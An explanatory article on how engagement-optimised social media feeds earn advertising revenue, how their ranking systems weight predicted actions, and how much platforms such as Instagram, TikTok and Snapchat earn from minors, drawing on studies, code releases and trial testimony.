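# Engagement-Optimised Feeds, Advertising Revenue and Platforms' Resistance to Protecting Young Users

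## How do advertising-funded feeds make money and choose what to show?

A social media feed is a stream of posts, photographs and videos that software selects and orders separately for each user. The companies that run the largest feeds, including Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, YouTube, Snap and X (formerly Twitter), charge most users nothing. They earn most of their income by selling advertisers space between posts.

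Many of those users are minors (people under 18). Parents, researchers and regulators have pressed the companies for protective design changes, which are changes to a product's features or defaults that aim to reduce harm to minors, such as a daily time limit or hidden like counts. Some of these changes would reduce the time young people spend on the feed, and the companies sell the advertising shown during that time. People disagree about how far this conflict explains what platforms do, and much of the disagreement depends on how the business works.

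Economists and media scholars call such a market an attention economy. People's attention is the scarce good, and media companies gather it and sell it to advertisers. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. *Economics of Information Overload* (Conversable Economist, 2015) opens with his line, from a 1971 essay, that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon's reasoning, quoted more fully in Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015), was that information consumes its recipients' attention, so a glut of information leaves them short of attention and in need of some way to allocate it.

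Simon was writing about the design of organisations, not advertising. Newspapers and television stations were already selling audiences to advertisers, but every reader got the same front page. In a feed, the platform records how each person responds to each item and uses that record to choose the next one.

### Where the money comes from

A feed's advertising revenue is the product of four quantities:

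revenue = users × time per user × ad load × price per impression

Ad load is the number of advertisements shown per unit of time, and an impression is one showing of one advertisement to one user. A hypothetical platform with a million daily users, who each spend 50 minutes a day on it and see one advertisement every two minutes, earns $125,000 a day if each impression brings in half a cent. If time per user falls to 45 minutes and nothing else changes, it earns $112,500 a day.

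Usually at least one other factor in the formula changes too. The platform could recover the loss by showing an advertisement every 108 seconds instead of every 120, though some users might find the feed more tiresome and leave. Advertisers competing for fewer impressions might also bid up the price. The formula shows where a time limit would reduce revenue and what could offset the loss, but because it is true by definition, it cannot predict how large the loss would be.

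In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10% more ad impressions than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). Together, these increases imply ad revenue growth of about 25% (1.10 × 1.14), which matches the reported 26% after allowing for rounding. Impressions combine the first three quantities in the formula, so the 10% could reflect more people, longer visits or denser advertising. Some of it probably came from more people, since MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reported that the number of users also rose. The two percentages alone do not show how much came from longer visits.

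An auction sets the price of each ad impression. Whenever a user scrolls to an advertising slot, software compares, within a fraction of a second, the bids of advertisers who want to reach someone like that user. Many advertisers bid for a result, such as a purchase or an app installation, rather than for the impression itself, so the platform multiplies each bid by its estimate of the chance that this user will produce that result.

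Suppose a shoe shop offers $20 per purchase and the platform estimates a 0.05% chance that showing its ad to a user will lead to one. The shop's bid is worth one cent for that showing. A games company offers only $2 per installation, but the platform estimates a 0.8% chance of an installation, so its bid is worth 1.6 cents and wins. Under a common auction design, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, which here is $1.25 per installation. Platforms often also adjust the ranking for ad quality, because irritating ads can drive people away.

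Some minutes of viewing are therefore worth more than others. A minute from an adult with a salary in a rich country, in the weeks before Christmas, attracts far more bids than a minute from a 14-year-old in February. Someone who has already scrolled past thirty advertisements in an evening is less likely to respond to the next. An advertisement also has little time to work in a format where users swipe every few seconds. A rule that removed 5% of a platform's minutes might reduce its revenue by 2% or by 8%, depending on whose minutes they were.

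### How the software picks the next post

Platforms influence how much time each user spends mainly through the recommender system, the software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Most large feeds use engagement optimisation, which means ranking items by how much engagement they are likely to produce. Engagement is measured use of the service, such as watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) likens more engagement to more space on which a platform can sell advertisements.

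X, the only major social network to have released parts of its recommendation code, offers the most detailed public view of such a system. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports researchers' view that the January 2026 release fell short of useful transparency. Releases in May and August added a good deal more, and the August release included the numbers used to calculate the ranking.

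The system first gathers candidate posts. The documentation for X's May release (X, 2026) describes two main sources. One is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search across the whole platform, in which the system turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Many recommender systems also use collaborative filtering, which Fedorova and colleagues explain as using one person's response to an item to help predict how similar people will respond to it. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

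A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, then uses the user's engagement history to estimate how likely they are to take various actions in response to each candidate. The May documentation lists fifteen such actions, including ones the platform wants, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching the video and following the author, and ones it doesn't, such as tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. According to the code walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the list had grown to about sixty predictions by August, including how many seconds the user would spend looking.

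Meta has not released comparable code, but its public descriptions show the same pattern. Among other things, its *Facebook Reels AI system* predicts how long a person will watch a video, and its *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* predicts the chance that the person will stop watching within three seconds. Meta explained in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that it also bases some predictions on surveys of users.

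The system then combines the predictions into one score. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights in the August code as 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying the post's link. A report to moderators had a weight of −234. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done, so it was a mistake to conclude, as many users did, that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions have larger weights, without which they would hardly affect the score. For example, a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply each add 0.05.

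Predicted viewing time also counted directly. Each second had a weight of 0.004, so a predicted 30-second view added the same amount to the score as a 24% chance of a like.

The system sorts posts by score, then adjusts the order. A second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system selects 50 of the few thousand candidates and shows the user 35, with the other 15 available to replace posts that later checks remove. It adds advertisements last. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also reports that the software places advertisements only beside posts it classes as safe for brands, and will move ordinary posts to make that possible.

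The system uses the user's recent responses to build each new feed, so a long look at one video this evening can change both the candidate posts and the system's predictions tomorrow. These responses show how people behave, which is not always what they would choose. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

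### Three videos and one changed weight

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a platform predicts whether a teenage user will take each of three actions on three videos. The weights are 1 for finishing the video, 10 for sharing it and −5 for tapping "not interested".

| Video | Chance of finishing | Chance of sharing | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score if the last weight is −10 |
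|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Dance clip | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The street fight first scores 1 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.04 − 5 × 0.08 = 0.90, which puts it at the top of the feed. Doubling the penalty for "not interested" moves it to the bottom and puts the guitar lesson first, even though the videos and the predictions about the user are unchanged. This user has a 40% chance of finishing the guitar lesson, compared with 90% for the fight, so a platform that judges its feed by tonight's watch time would record the new weight as a loss.

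Real weights change often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted this after an earlier code release in 2023, and it is still true. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release, tracked the "not interested" weight from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. The weight of a like rose proportionally more over the same months, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

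Platforms may change their feeds for reasons that are not commercial, or not obviously so. In July 2026 X began to favour posts between people who follow each other. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that without this the replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". In the code, the change raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual followers, so friends whose posts the user is unlikely to answer gain little. A change that makes the feed friendlier can also be intended to increase conversation, and therefore use.

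### How a change gets launched

Large platforms usually test such changes first. They run A/B tests, experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. To test a pause after an hour in teenagers' feeds, engineers might switch it on for a random 1% of teenage accounts and leave another random 1% unchanged. After four weeks, analysts compare the two groups on minutes per day, days of use, advertising revenue and perhaps survey answers. Because the accounts were assigned at random, any difference too large to be explained by chance is an effect of the pause.

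Team targets affect how a company acts on test results. Product teams commonly work towards a numerical goal for the quarter or half-year. If the feed team's goal is time spent, a test that shows 3% less time is a failure for that team, even if a safety team would call the same result a success. Whether the pause launches then depends on which goal matters more to senior managers and whether anyone measured the benefit.

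If a company tends to launch whatever raises engagement and shelve whatever lowers it, its product can become more absorbing without anyone intending it. Forty launches that each raise time spent by a quarter of a percent would together raise it by more than 10%, because the gains compound.

A four-week test can also miss an effect that takes a year to build, such as a habit, fatigue with the product or a change in sleep. Companies can catch some slow effects with a holdout, a small group that goes without a change for months after everyone else has it. Results from a trial on 1% of accounts may differ from what would happen if everyone's feed paused at ten o'clock, because teenagers in the trial still get messages from classmates whose feeds do not pause.

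The slow effects matter commercially because a feed can increase engagement in a single visit while making people less likely to keep coming back over the following weeks or years. Someone who uses a feed for 60 minutes a day, 20 days a month, spends 1,200 minutes on it. If the same person used a calmer feed for only 50 minutes a day, but on 26 days, the total would be 1,300. A platform that looks far enough ahead therefore has a selfish reason to avoid exhausting or disgusting its users.

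That reason has limits. Retention takes months to measure, while session time changes within days, so companies with quarterly targets have more reason to optimise for session time. People may also return every day to a product they wish they used less, so good retention is weak evidence that a product benefits its users.

### Features around the ranking

Ranking determines which item comes next, but other features affect whether the user reaches it. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll loads more items before the user reaches the bottom, so the feed has no natural stopping point. Both can make visits longer. Notifications, the alerts that a phone displays when the app is closed, can make visits more frequent. Streaks can have the same effect because they count the consecutive days on which two people have exchanged messages and reset to zero after a missed day.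 Public like counts give people who post a reason to come back and check.

These features and the recommender system reinforce each other. With autoplay on, videos keep playing when the user does nothing, and the system can treat this viewing as a response. Notifications can depend on their own set of predictions. For example, Meta lists a separate AI system for notifications on both Facebook and Instagram, alongside those for the feed and short videos.

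Even so, a platform or a legislature can change one part of a feed's design and leave the rest. A rule might require a non-personalised feed for minors, which the platform orders without making predictions about the individual, typically by showing recent posts from the accounts a person follows. Such a feed could still autoplay, scroll without end and send alerts at midnight. A ban on autoplay would not change the weights in the ranking formula.

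## How much do short-form video and young users earn for platforms?

When a change shortens teenagers' visits, a platform loses the revenue it would have earned in that time. Companies publish little about how much they earn from short-form video and almost nothing about how much they earn from minors. Meta's chief executive told a jury in 2026 that teenagers bring in less than 1% of the company's advertising revenue. A Harvard team had earlier estimated that minors brought in 16% of Instagram's US advertising revenue in 2022, and 41% of Snapchat's. A company that expects to lose a third of its advertising revenue from minors has much more reason to resist if they bring in 41% of the total than if they bring in 1%.

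### What short-form video earns

Short-form video means brief, usually vertical videos that play in a continuous feed. TikTok built its business on the format, and Meta and YouTube launched Reels and Shorts to compete.

Meta does not list Reels revenue separately in its accounts. But when the company reported its results for the third quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said Reels had an annual revenue run rate of more than $50 billion, according to Marketing Dive. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. This one equals at least $12.5 billion every three months, about a quarter of the $51.2 billion in total revenue that Meta reported for the period. Run rates depend on which weeks a company scales up, because advertisers spend most before Christmas. Marketing Dive attributes the figure to Instagram Reels, but it may also include Reels on Facebook.

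The $50 billion a year is also a gross figure. Someone who watches Reels for twenty minutes might otherwise have spent ten of them looking at friends' photographs on Meta's apps, and would have seen advertisements there too. Meta would therefore lose less than $50 billion a year if Reels disappeared, though only the company has the data to estimate how much less.

Meta's total advertising revenue is more certain, because it comes from quarterly accounts. It was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), and $63.06 billion in the third, according to EconoTimes. That was almost 98% of the company's revenue. If Reels has only matched Meta's 26% growth over the year, its run rate is now above $60 billion, but this is an extrapolation, and Meta has not disclosed the figure.

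Comparable figures for YouTube and TikTok are harder to find. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, reports YouTube's advertising revenue as a single sum that combines Shorts with longer videos. ByteDance, the private Chinese company that created TikTok, does not publish accounts as Meta and Alphabet do, so outsiders rely on revenue models from market research firms such as eMarketer. *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in revenue from U.S. youth* (Raffoul, Ward and colleagues, 2023), the source of the Harvard estimate, uses an eMarketer projection for TikTok. The paper's results imply that eMarketer expected TikTok to sell roughly $6 billion of advertising in the United States in 2022. That figure excludes the rest of the world, and TikTok has grown a great deal since then.

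### How many advertisements, and at what price

A minute of short video can earn a platform less than a minute of scrolling through photographs, because the user sees fewer advertisements. Suppose a user looks at each photograph for five seconds and each video for twenty, and the platform places an advertisement after every sixth item in both feeds. The photo feed shows two advertisements a minute, and the video feed shows one every two minutes. The video advertisements would have to sell for four times the price to earn as much per minute.

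Short-form video advertisements may well sell for more than picture advertisements, since they fill the screen and play with sound, with nothing beside them to distract the viewer. The platform could also show them more often. But viewers can quickly swipe past them, and each one interrupts the feed more than a picture that viewers barely notice as they scroll.

New formats can also hold down a company's average price while the price of every format rises. Suppose an ordinary feed advertisement costs $10 per thousand impressions and a video advertisement costs $5. If both prices rise by 10% in a year while video's share of impressions grows from 10% to 20%, the average price rises only about 4%, from $9.50 to $9.90. Something similar happened at Meta in the third quarter of 2025, when the average price per advertisement rose 10% and, Marketing Dive reports, growth in less lucrative formats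 and regions slightly offset the gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 14% more impressions and a 12% higher average price than a year before, so the extra volume was not preventing prices from rising.

Alphabet told investors in October 2025 that Shorts had begun to earn more per hour watched in the United States than YouTube's traditional in-stream video. If that also holds for young viewers, a rule that moved an hour of their time from Shorts to longer videos would cost YouTube money without reducing their total viewing time.

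### The Harvard estimate

Raffoul and colleagues, at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital, produced the first public estimate of how much the large platforms earn from minors. No platform publishes its revenue by age, so they based the estimate on outside data. They took population figures from the US Census. A survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use, showed which services minors used in 2021, and a Pew Research survey of 1,502 people did the same for adults. Qustodio, a parental-control software company, provided data on how many minutes a day minors spent on each app. eMarketer provided the same data for adults and a projection of each platform's US advertising revenue for 2022.

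Surveys report broad age bands, such as 30 to 49, so the researchers converted the bands into smooth curves. For each platform, they drew values from within the surveys' margins of error and fitted one curve for the number of users at each age and another for the minutes those users spent. They then used a search routine to find the curves that best matched both the survey data and eMarketer's revenue figure. They averaged the hundred best fits for each platform and took their uncertainty ranges from the spread.

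*Social media platforms generate billions in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth* (2023), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion a year from advertising to young U.S. users: $2.1 billion from children aged 12 and under and $8.6 billion from teenagers. The table below shows the results for the three platforms with large short-video feeds. The last column divides the teenage revenue by the study's count of teenage users.

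| Platform | US users under 18 | Minors' share of US ad revenue | Revenue from ages 13–17 | Revenue per teenage user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 16.7 million | 16% | $4.0 billion | about $310 |
| TikTok | 19.0 million | 35% | $2.0 billion | about $125 |
| YouTube | 49.8 million | 27% | $1.2 billion | about $65 |

Snapchat had the highest share, at 41%. Facebook and Twitter, whose users are older, had about 2% each. Minors made up a much smaller part of Instagram's business than of TikTok's, but Instagram earned twice as much from teenagers because it sold about five times as much advertising in the United States.

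Some of the inputs are weak. Children whose families install parental-control software may spend more or less time on the platforms than other children. The survey asked about watching online video in general, so the YouTube numbers partly reflect other sites. Qustodio had no figure for minors' time on Twitter, so the researchers assumed five minutes a day because the least-used app it listed was at ten. eMarketer does not disclose how it makes its projections, and the researchers downloaded them in April 2022, when most of the year was still to come.

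A larger problem is that the model values every minute on a platform equally, whoever is watching. Raffoul and colleagues say they assumed this because they lacked data. A group's share of revenue in the model is therefore the same as its share of minutes. The 16% for Instagram means that minors accounted for about 16% of the time people in the United States spent on the app, which the model converts into dollars at the average rate. The uncertainty ranges reflect sampling error and imperfect fit, but not the chance that a teenager's minute earns less than average.

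It probably does, because advertisers bid more for adults with salaries. If a minor's minute earns a fraction *r* of what an adult's earns, and minors spend a share *s* of the minutes, their share of revenue is:

share of revenue = (r × s) / (r × s + 1 − s)

Instagram's 16% falls to 8.7% at half the adult rate and to 4.5% at a quarter. Snapchat's 41% falls only to about 26% at half the adult rate, so minors would remain a large part of its US business even at a steep discount.

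### What executives told juries

However, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified in February 2026 that it makes "less money from teens than from any other demographic on the app". He was speaking at a trial in Los Angeles over whether Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young user through addictive design. Mosseri said that teenagers tend not to click on advertisements and that many have no disposable income (Newsday, 2026).

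Teenagers could still bring in billions of dollars if that answer is right. Those aged 13 to 17 cover only five birth years, so they could easily bring in less than people in their thirties. Mosseri's reasons are more informative than the ranking because they include a factor the Harvard model had to leave out. Many advertisers bid for results, so impressions shown to teenagers who rarely click or buy sell for less.

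A week later, Zuckerberg told the jury that teenagers account for less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). He was under oath and in a position to know, but he was answering Meta's own lawyer as the company defended itself against the charge of hooking children for profit, and the news reports give no calculation behind the figure. Bryn Austin, the Harvard study's senior author, was also arguing a case when she said in the university's announcement that platforms have "overwhelming financial incentives" to delay protecting children. Her conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every minute users spend on a platform earns the same advertising revenue.

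### Can 16% and less than 1% both be right?

The Harvard percentage covers everyone under 18 on one app in the United States, while Zuckerberg's covers teenagers across all of Meta. Meta's largest app has an older audience, and most of Meta's users live outside the United States.

Those differences account for much of the gap. The study's 2022 estimate for US teenagers on Instagram was $4 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Meta took in nearly $201 billion worldwide in 2025, which makes the estimate 2% of that revenue. That percentage understates teenagers' share, because Meta's revenue grew a great deal between 2022 and 2025 and the estimate leaves out teenagers on Facebook and outside the United States. The change of scope therefore lowers the share from 16% to somewhere above 2%, and something else must explain the rest of the gap.

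Lower ad prices for teenagers are the most likely explanation. If US teenagers' minutes on Instagram earned half the average rate, the $4 billion estimate would fall to $2 billion, or 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. If they earned a quarter of the average rate, revenue from teenagers in other countries could also fit under Zuckerberg's ceiling.

False birth dates could account for some of it, because a 15-year-old who signed up with one counts as an adult in any tally based on stated ages. Zuckerberg acknowledged in the same testimony that "a meaningful number" of young users get onto Instagram by lying about their age. Lawyers showed the jury internal documents that put the number of users under 13 at more than 4 million. The Harvard team used outside surveys and estimated just under 4 million in the United States, although the two figures may not cover the same year or territory. Better age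 checks will reduce the problem but not end it. Commercial age-checking methods may still class up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, according to PPC Land's account of Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states.

Still, false birth dates alone could not turn 16% into 1%, because fifteen-sixteenths of minors' revenue would have to come through accounts with adult ages. They matter more near the threshold. If a third of teenagers' revenue came through such accounts, the company's figures would show a true share of 1.4% as 0.9%.

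The definition of a young user also varies. Zuckerberg referred to teens, which excludes the $801 million in revenue that Raffoul and colleagues attributed to Instagram users aged 12 and under. Meta's rules bar those children from the app, so an official count of revenue by age might well show no revenue from them.

Zuckerberg's figure is therefore believable for accounts that Meta classes as teenage, across all its apps and countries. The Harvard figure is a reasonable estimate of under-18s' share of the time spent on Instagram in the US, but is probably too high as an estimate of their share of revenue. It also covers only the US in 2022, so multiplying it by the $50 billion run rate for Reels, which is worldwide and may include a second app, would be misleading. Neither figure is much help in estimating what Snapchat or TikTok earns from young people, who make up far more of their audiences.

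### What a cut in minutes would cost

A rough estimate of the cost of a protective design change needs only two numbers:

loss of revenue = minors' share of revenue × proportional cut in their minutes

If minors bring in 16% of revenue and a change cuts their time on the platform by 30%, the platform loses 4.8% of its revenue. If they bring in 1%, it loses 0.3%.

| Minors' share of revenue | 10% cut in their minutes | 30% cut | 50% cut |
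|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (close to Zuckerberg's ceiling for teenagers, all of Meta) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 16% (Harvard estimate, Instagram in the US) | 1.6% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| 35% (Harvard estimate, TikTok in the US) | 3.5% | 10.5% | 17.5% |
| 41% (Harvard estimate, Snapchat in the US) | 4.1% | 12.3% | 20.5% |

A loss of 0.3% of Meta's total revenue would have been about $600 million in 2025. Although large for a product team, that sum is small for a company whose revenue was growing by more than 25% a year in mid-2026.

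Profit falls by a larger percentage than revenue when teenagers watch less, because a platform saves a little on computing but still pays for its engineers, offices and most of its data centres. Meta kept 31 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. If its costs did not fall at all, losing 0.3% of revenue would cut that profit by about 1%, and losing 4.8% would cut it by about 15%. The same percentage loss of revenue would cut profit by a larger percentage at a company with thinner margins.

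The cut in minutes is as uncertain as the share of revenue, because a limit affects only the people who would have exceeded it. If seven out of ten teenagers spend 40 minutes a day on an app, two spend 100 minutes and one spends four hours, together they spend 720 minutes. A two-hour limit would affect only the heaviest user, who would lose two hours, and would reduce the total by 17%. A one-hour limit would take 40 minutes each from two of the others and three hours from the heaviest user, reducing the total by 36%, more than twice as much.

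The formula also assigns every lost minute the average revenue. A heavy user's fourth hour is likely to earn less than the first because the user has already seen so many advertisements, so a limit that removes only late hours should cost less than the table suggests. Platforms could also recover part of the loss by raising prices or showing more advertisements. However, the loss would be larger if some adults used the app less because the teenagers they know were less active on it. It would also be larger if the system mistook young-looking adults for minors, because it would then restrict some of the most valuable users as well as minors, who are the least valuable.

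Nor does the formula include what happens in later years. For a platform, that may be most of what a 13-year-old is worth.

### What a teenager is worth later

Marketers measure a customer's long-term worth as lifetime value, the revenue they expect over all the years the customer stays. They often give less weight to revenue from later years, and they use the result to decide how much to spend on attracting a customer.

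In February 2026, John Chandler, an expert witness for New Mexico, told a Santa Fe jury that Meta had put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old at about $270, as Swift (2026) reports in *NM expert details Meta's zeal to 'acquire teens'*. He was testifying in the state's case against Meta over harm to young users. Chandler also presented internal documents as evidence that Meta had pursued 10- to 12-year-olds and young teenagers because their lifetime value was higher. Salvatore (2026) reports in *Teens Worth $270 Each To Facebook, NM Jury Hears* that, according to Chandler, the company also drew up profiles of typical users as young as nine.

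The $270 figure had already appeared in the complaint that a coalition of states filed against Meta in October 2023, so the estimate is at least three years old. The Western Journal, a conservative news site, quotes a commentator's claim that $270 was a worldwide average and that American teenagers are worth ten times as much. That claim is unconfirmed, but it matters when comparing Meta's figure with the Harvard estimate, which implies that a US teenager on Instagram brought in about $310 in a single year, more than Meta's estimate for a lifetime. If American teenagers are worth about $2,700 each, the two estimates are reasonably consistent. If $270 applies to Americans too, then either Meta's estimate dates from a time when it earned much less per user, or the Harvard figure is several times too high.

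Lifetime value depends on how long people stay, which Meta had also studied. According to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, an internal presentation from 2018 reported that people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20. It advised that the company had to attract people before they became teenagers to "win big with teens". Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that the plaintiff's side had misconstrued the document, and that it might refer to plans for separate services for children under 13.

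The comparison does not prove that joining early makes people stay. A child who gets onto Facebook at 11, against the rules, is probably keener on it than someone who waits until 20, and might have remained a loyal user even if they had joined at 15. But the presentation is good evidence of what people at Meta believed, and those beliefs guide the company's decisions. Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, made a similar argument in reply to Mosseri's testimony that Instagram earns little from teenagers. Lanier cited research showing that people who join a platform young tend to stay longer, and argued that this makes them a source of long-term profit.

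Teenagers also increase what a platform earns from other people. A teenager who joins gives classmates, and perhaps relatives, a reason to join. Teenagers also make videos that other people watch. When a 35-year-old watches a 16-year-old's dance clip, the Harvard model attributes the advertising revenue to the 35-year-old, and any company figure based on who saw the advertisement would presumably do the same. Marketing Dive notes that Instagram's users increasingly watch recommended videos by creators they do not follow, so teenagers' videos may be becoming more important to the platform relative to their friendships.

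None of this shows whether protecting teenagers would reduce their lifetime value. Mosseri told the Los Angeles court that "protecting minors in the long run is good for profit and business" (Fortune, 2026). Some invented figures show how the answer depends on whether teenagers keep using the platform as adults. Suppose a teenager brings in $10 a year from 13 to 17 and would bring in $50 a year from 18 to 27, but has only a 40% chance of still using the platform as an adult. The expected total is $50 from the teenage years and $200 from the adult ones. A protective change that cuts teenage minutes by 30% loses $15 of the teenage revenue. If the change also weakens the habit of using the app, and the chance of staying falls to 36%, the platform loses another $20. If it instead prevents some of the experiences that make teenagers delete the app, and the chance rises to 44%, the platform gains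 $20 and comes out $5 ahead.

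## Does ranking for engagement give users what they want?

If people watch more because they like what they see, ranking for engagement serves users as well as advertisers, and a rule that shortens teenagers' visits takes away something they enjoy. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, from stated preferences, which they report when asked. Engagement optimisation relies almost entirely on revealed preferences.

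### The case for trusting behaviour

Watching a video takes time, while answering a survey question takes almost none, and people may answer with what they think they ought to like. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches comedy every evening may prefer comedy. Behaviour is also far more plentiful than answers, so a feed that relied on answers would have little information about most of its users. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report in *You Know What You Will Like* that when the film-rating website MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate particular films, they ignored 98.8% of three million prompts.

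Personalisation also helps people find things. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a uniform bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. A teenager who likes an obscure style of guitar playing could not search through millions of new videos by hand. Most users also return day after day to apps they could delete in seconds.

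But people also act on impulse, out of habit or in anger, and a product's design can encourage all three.

### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turn this objection into a mathematical model. They compare the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest wants more and refills it, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. Refilling it would probably have been right if it had held salad.

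In the model, an impulsive self and a deliberate self share control of the user. The impulsive self reacts first to each item. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. While the deliberate self is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average, and watching means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the deliberate self wants another with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self.

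On average the deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and impulse adds another p/(1 − p). This gives two formulas:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user does not open the app at all.

Suppose every video lasts a minute and the user wants ten videos per visit on average. Each video is worth 2 points while the user wants it, and a minute spent elsewhere is worth 1 point. The table shows what happens as the feed appeals more to impulse, or if the videos instead hold the user's real interest for longer.

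| Feed | Videos the user wants | Extra videos watched on impulse | Minutes watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal to impulse (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some appeal (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Strong appeal (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Stronger still (p = 0.95) | 10 | 19 | 0 (would be 29) | 0 (would be −9) |
| More interesting videos (p = 0) | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

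Raising the appeal to impulse from 0 to 0.9 nearly doubles watch time, to 19 minutes, and cuts the value to the user by nine-tenths. The feed with more interesting videos also reaches 19 minutes, but its user gets 19 times as much value from that time as the user of the impulsive feed. An A/B test that counted only minutes per visit would record the same gain for both. If the platform then raised the appeal to impulse to 0.95, the user would quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The company would be baffled, because it had seen only gains until then.

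Appealing to impulse can sometimes benefit the user. For example, a livelier opening can make a video both harder to leave and more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues modelled cases where a stronger appeal to impulse can also add value. Watch time and value could increase together up to a point, but beyond it watch time kept rising while value fell.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy. It fails because it can observe how long people spend on the feed but not how much they value that time. Well-meaning engineers could therefore build a feed that takes up too much of users' time without any pressure from advertisers. The profit motive matters more once a company learns that users don't want to spend some of that time, because cutting it reduces revenue.

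In the model, users correctly foresee how a visit will go and stay away if it won't be worth it. This assumption favours platforms, because people who expect to watch for ten minutes and then watch for thirty could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also leaves out habit, which could make each visit more likely to lead to another.

### What it costs to retrain a feed

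Users can try to correct a feed by skipping what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out how far ahead they have to plan for this to be worthwhile. In this model, the user decides deliberately whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. One kind of item is tempting and holds people longer, but the user gets more value from the other kind. If enough other people actually prefer the tempting kind, the algorithm recommends it by default.

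To change that, the user has to turn the tempting item down, which means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. It pays only for users who look further ahead than this:

number of recommendations = value of preferred item / (value of preferred item − value of tempting item)

If the preferred item is worth 10 points and the tempting one 8, the user must look more than five recommendations ahead. If the tempting one is worth 9, that threshold rises to ten. Users who are less patient accept the tempting item and keep getting it. Shirali also found that a button for signalling disinterest helps, even if pressing it takes some effort. If that effort subtracts 1 point and the tempting item holds people twice as long as the preferred one, the threshold in the first example falls from five to 3.5.

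TikTok has a "Not Interested" button, which Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested with automated accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They trained an account to receive cooking videos, copied its history to other accounts, and had the copies behave differently over the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that pressed the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in an untrained account's feed.

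The button therefore works for people who find it, but TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. Its effect also did not always last. In 15 further runs, on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the researchers had some of the accounts start watching the rejected topic again. The topic made a significant comeback in 11 of those runs after skipping and in 5 after using the button.

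When a user starts watching a topic again, they may have changed their mind about it, but the system would get the same signal from someone who was trying to give up betting videos and had a bad night. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching influenced the feed more than following or liking did. It also found that the results of such audits go out of date quickly, so these percentages may already have changed.

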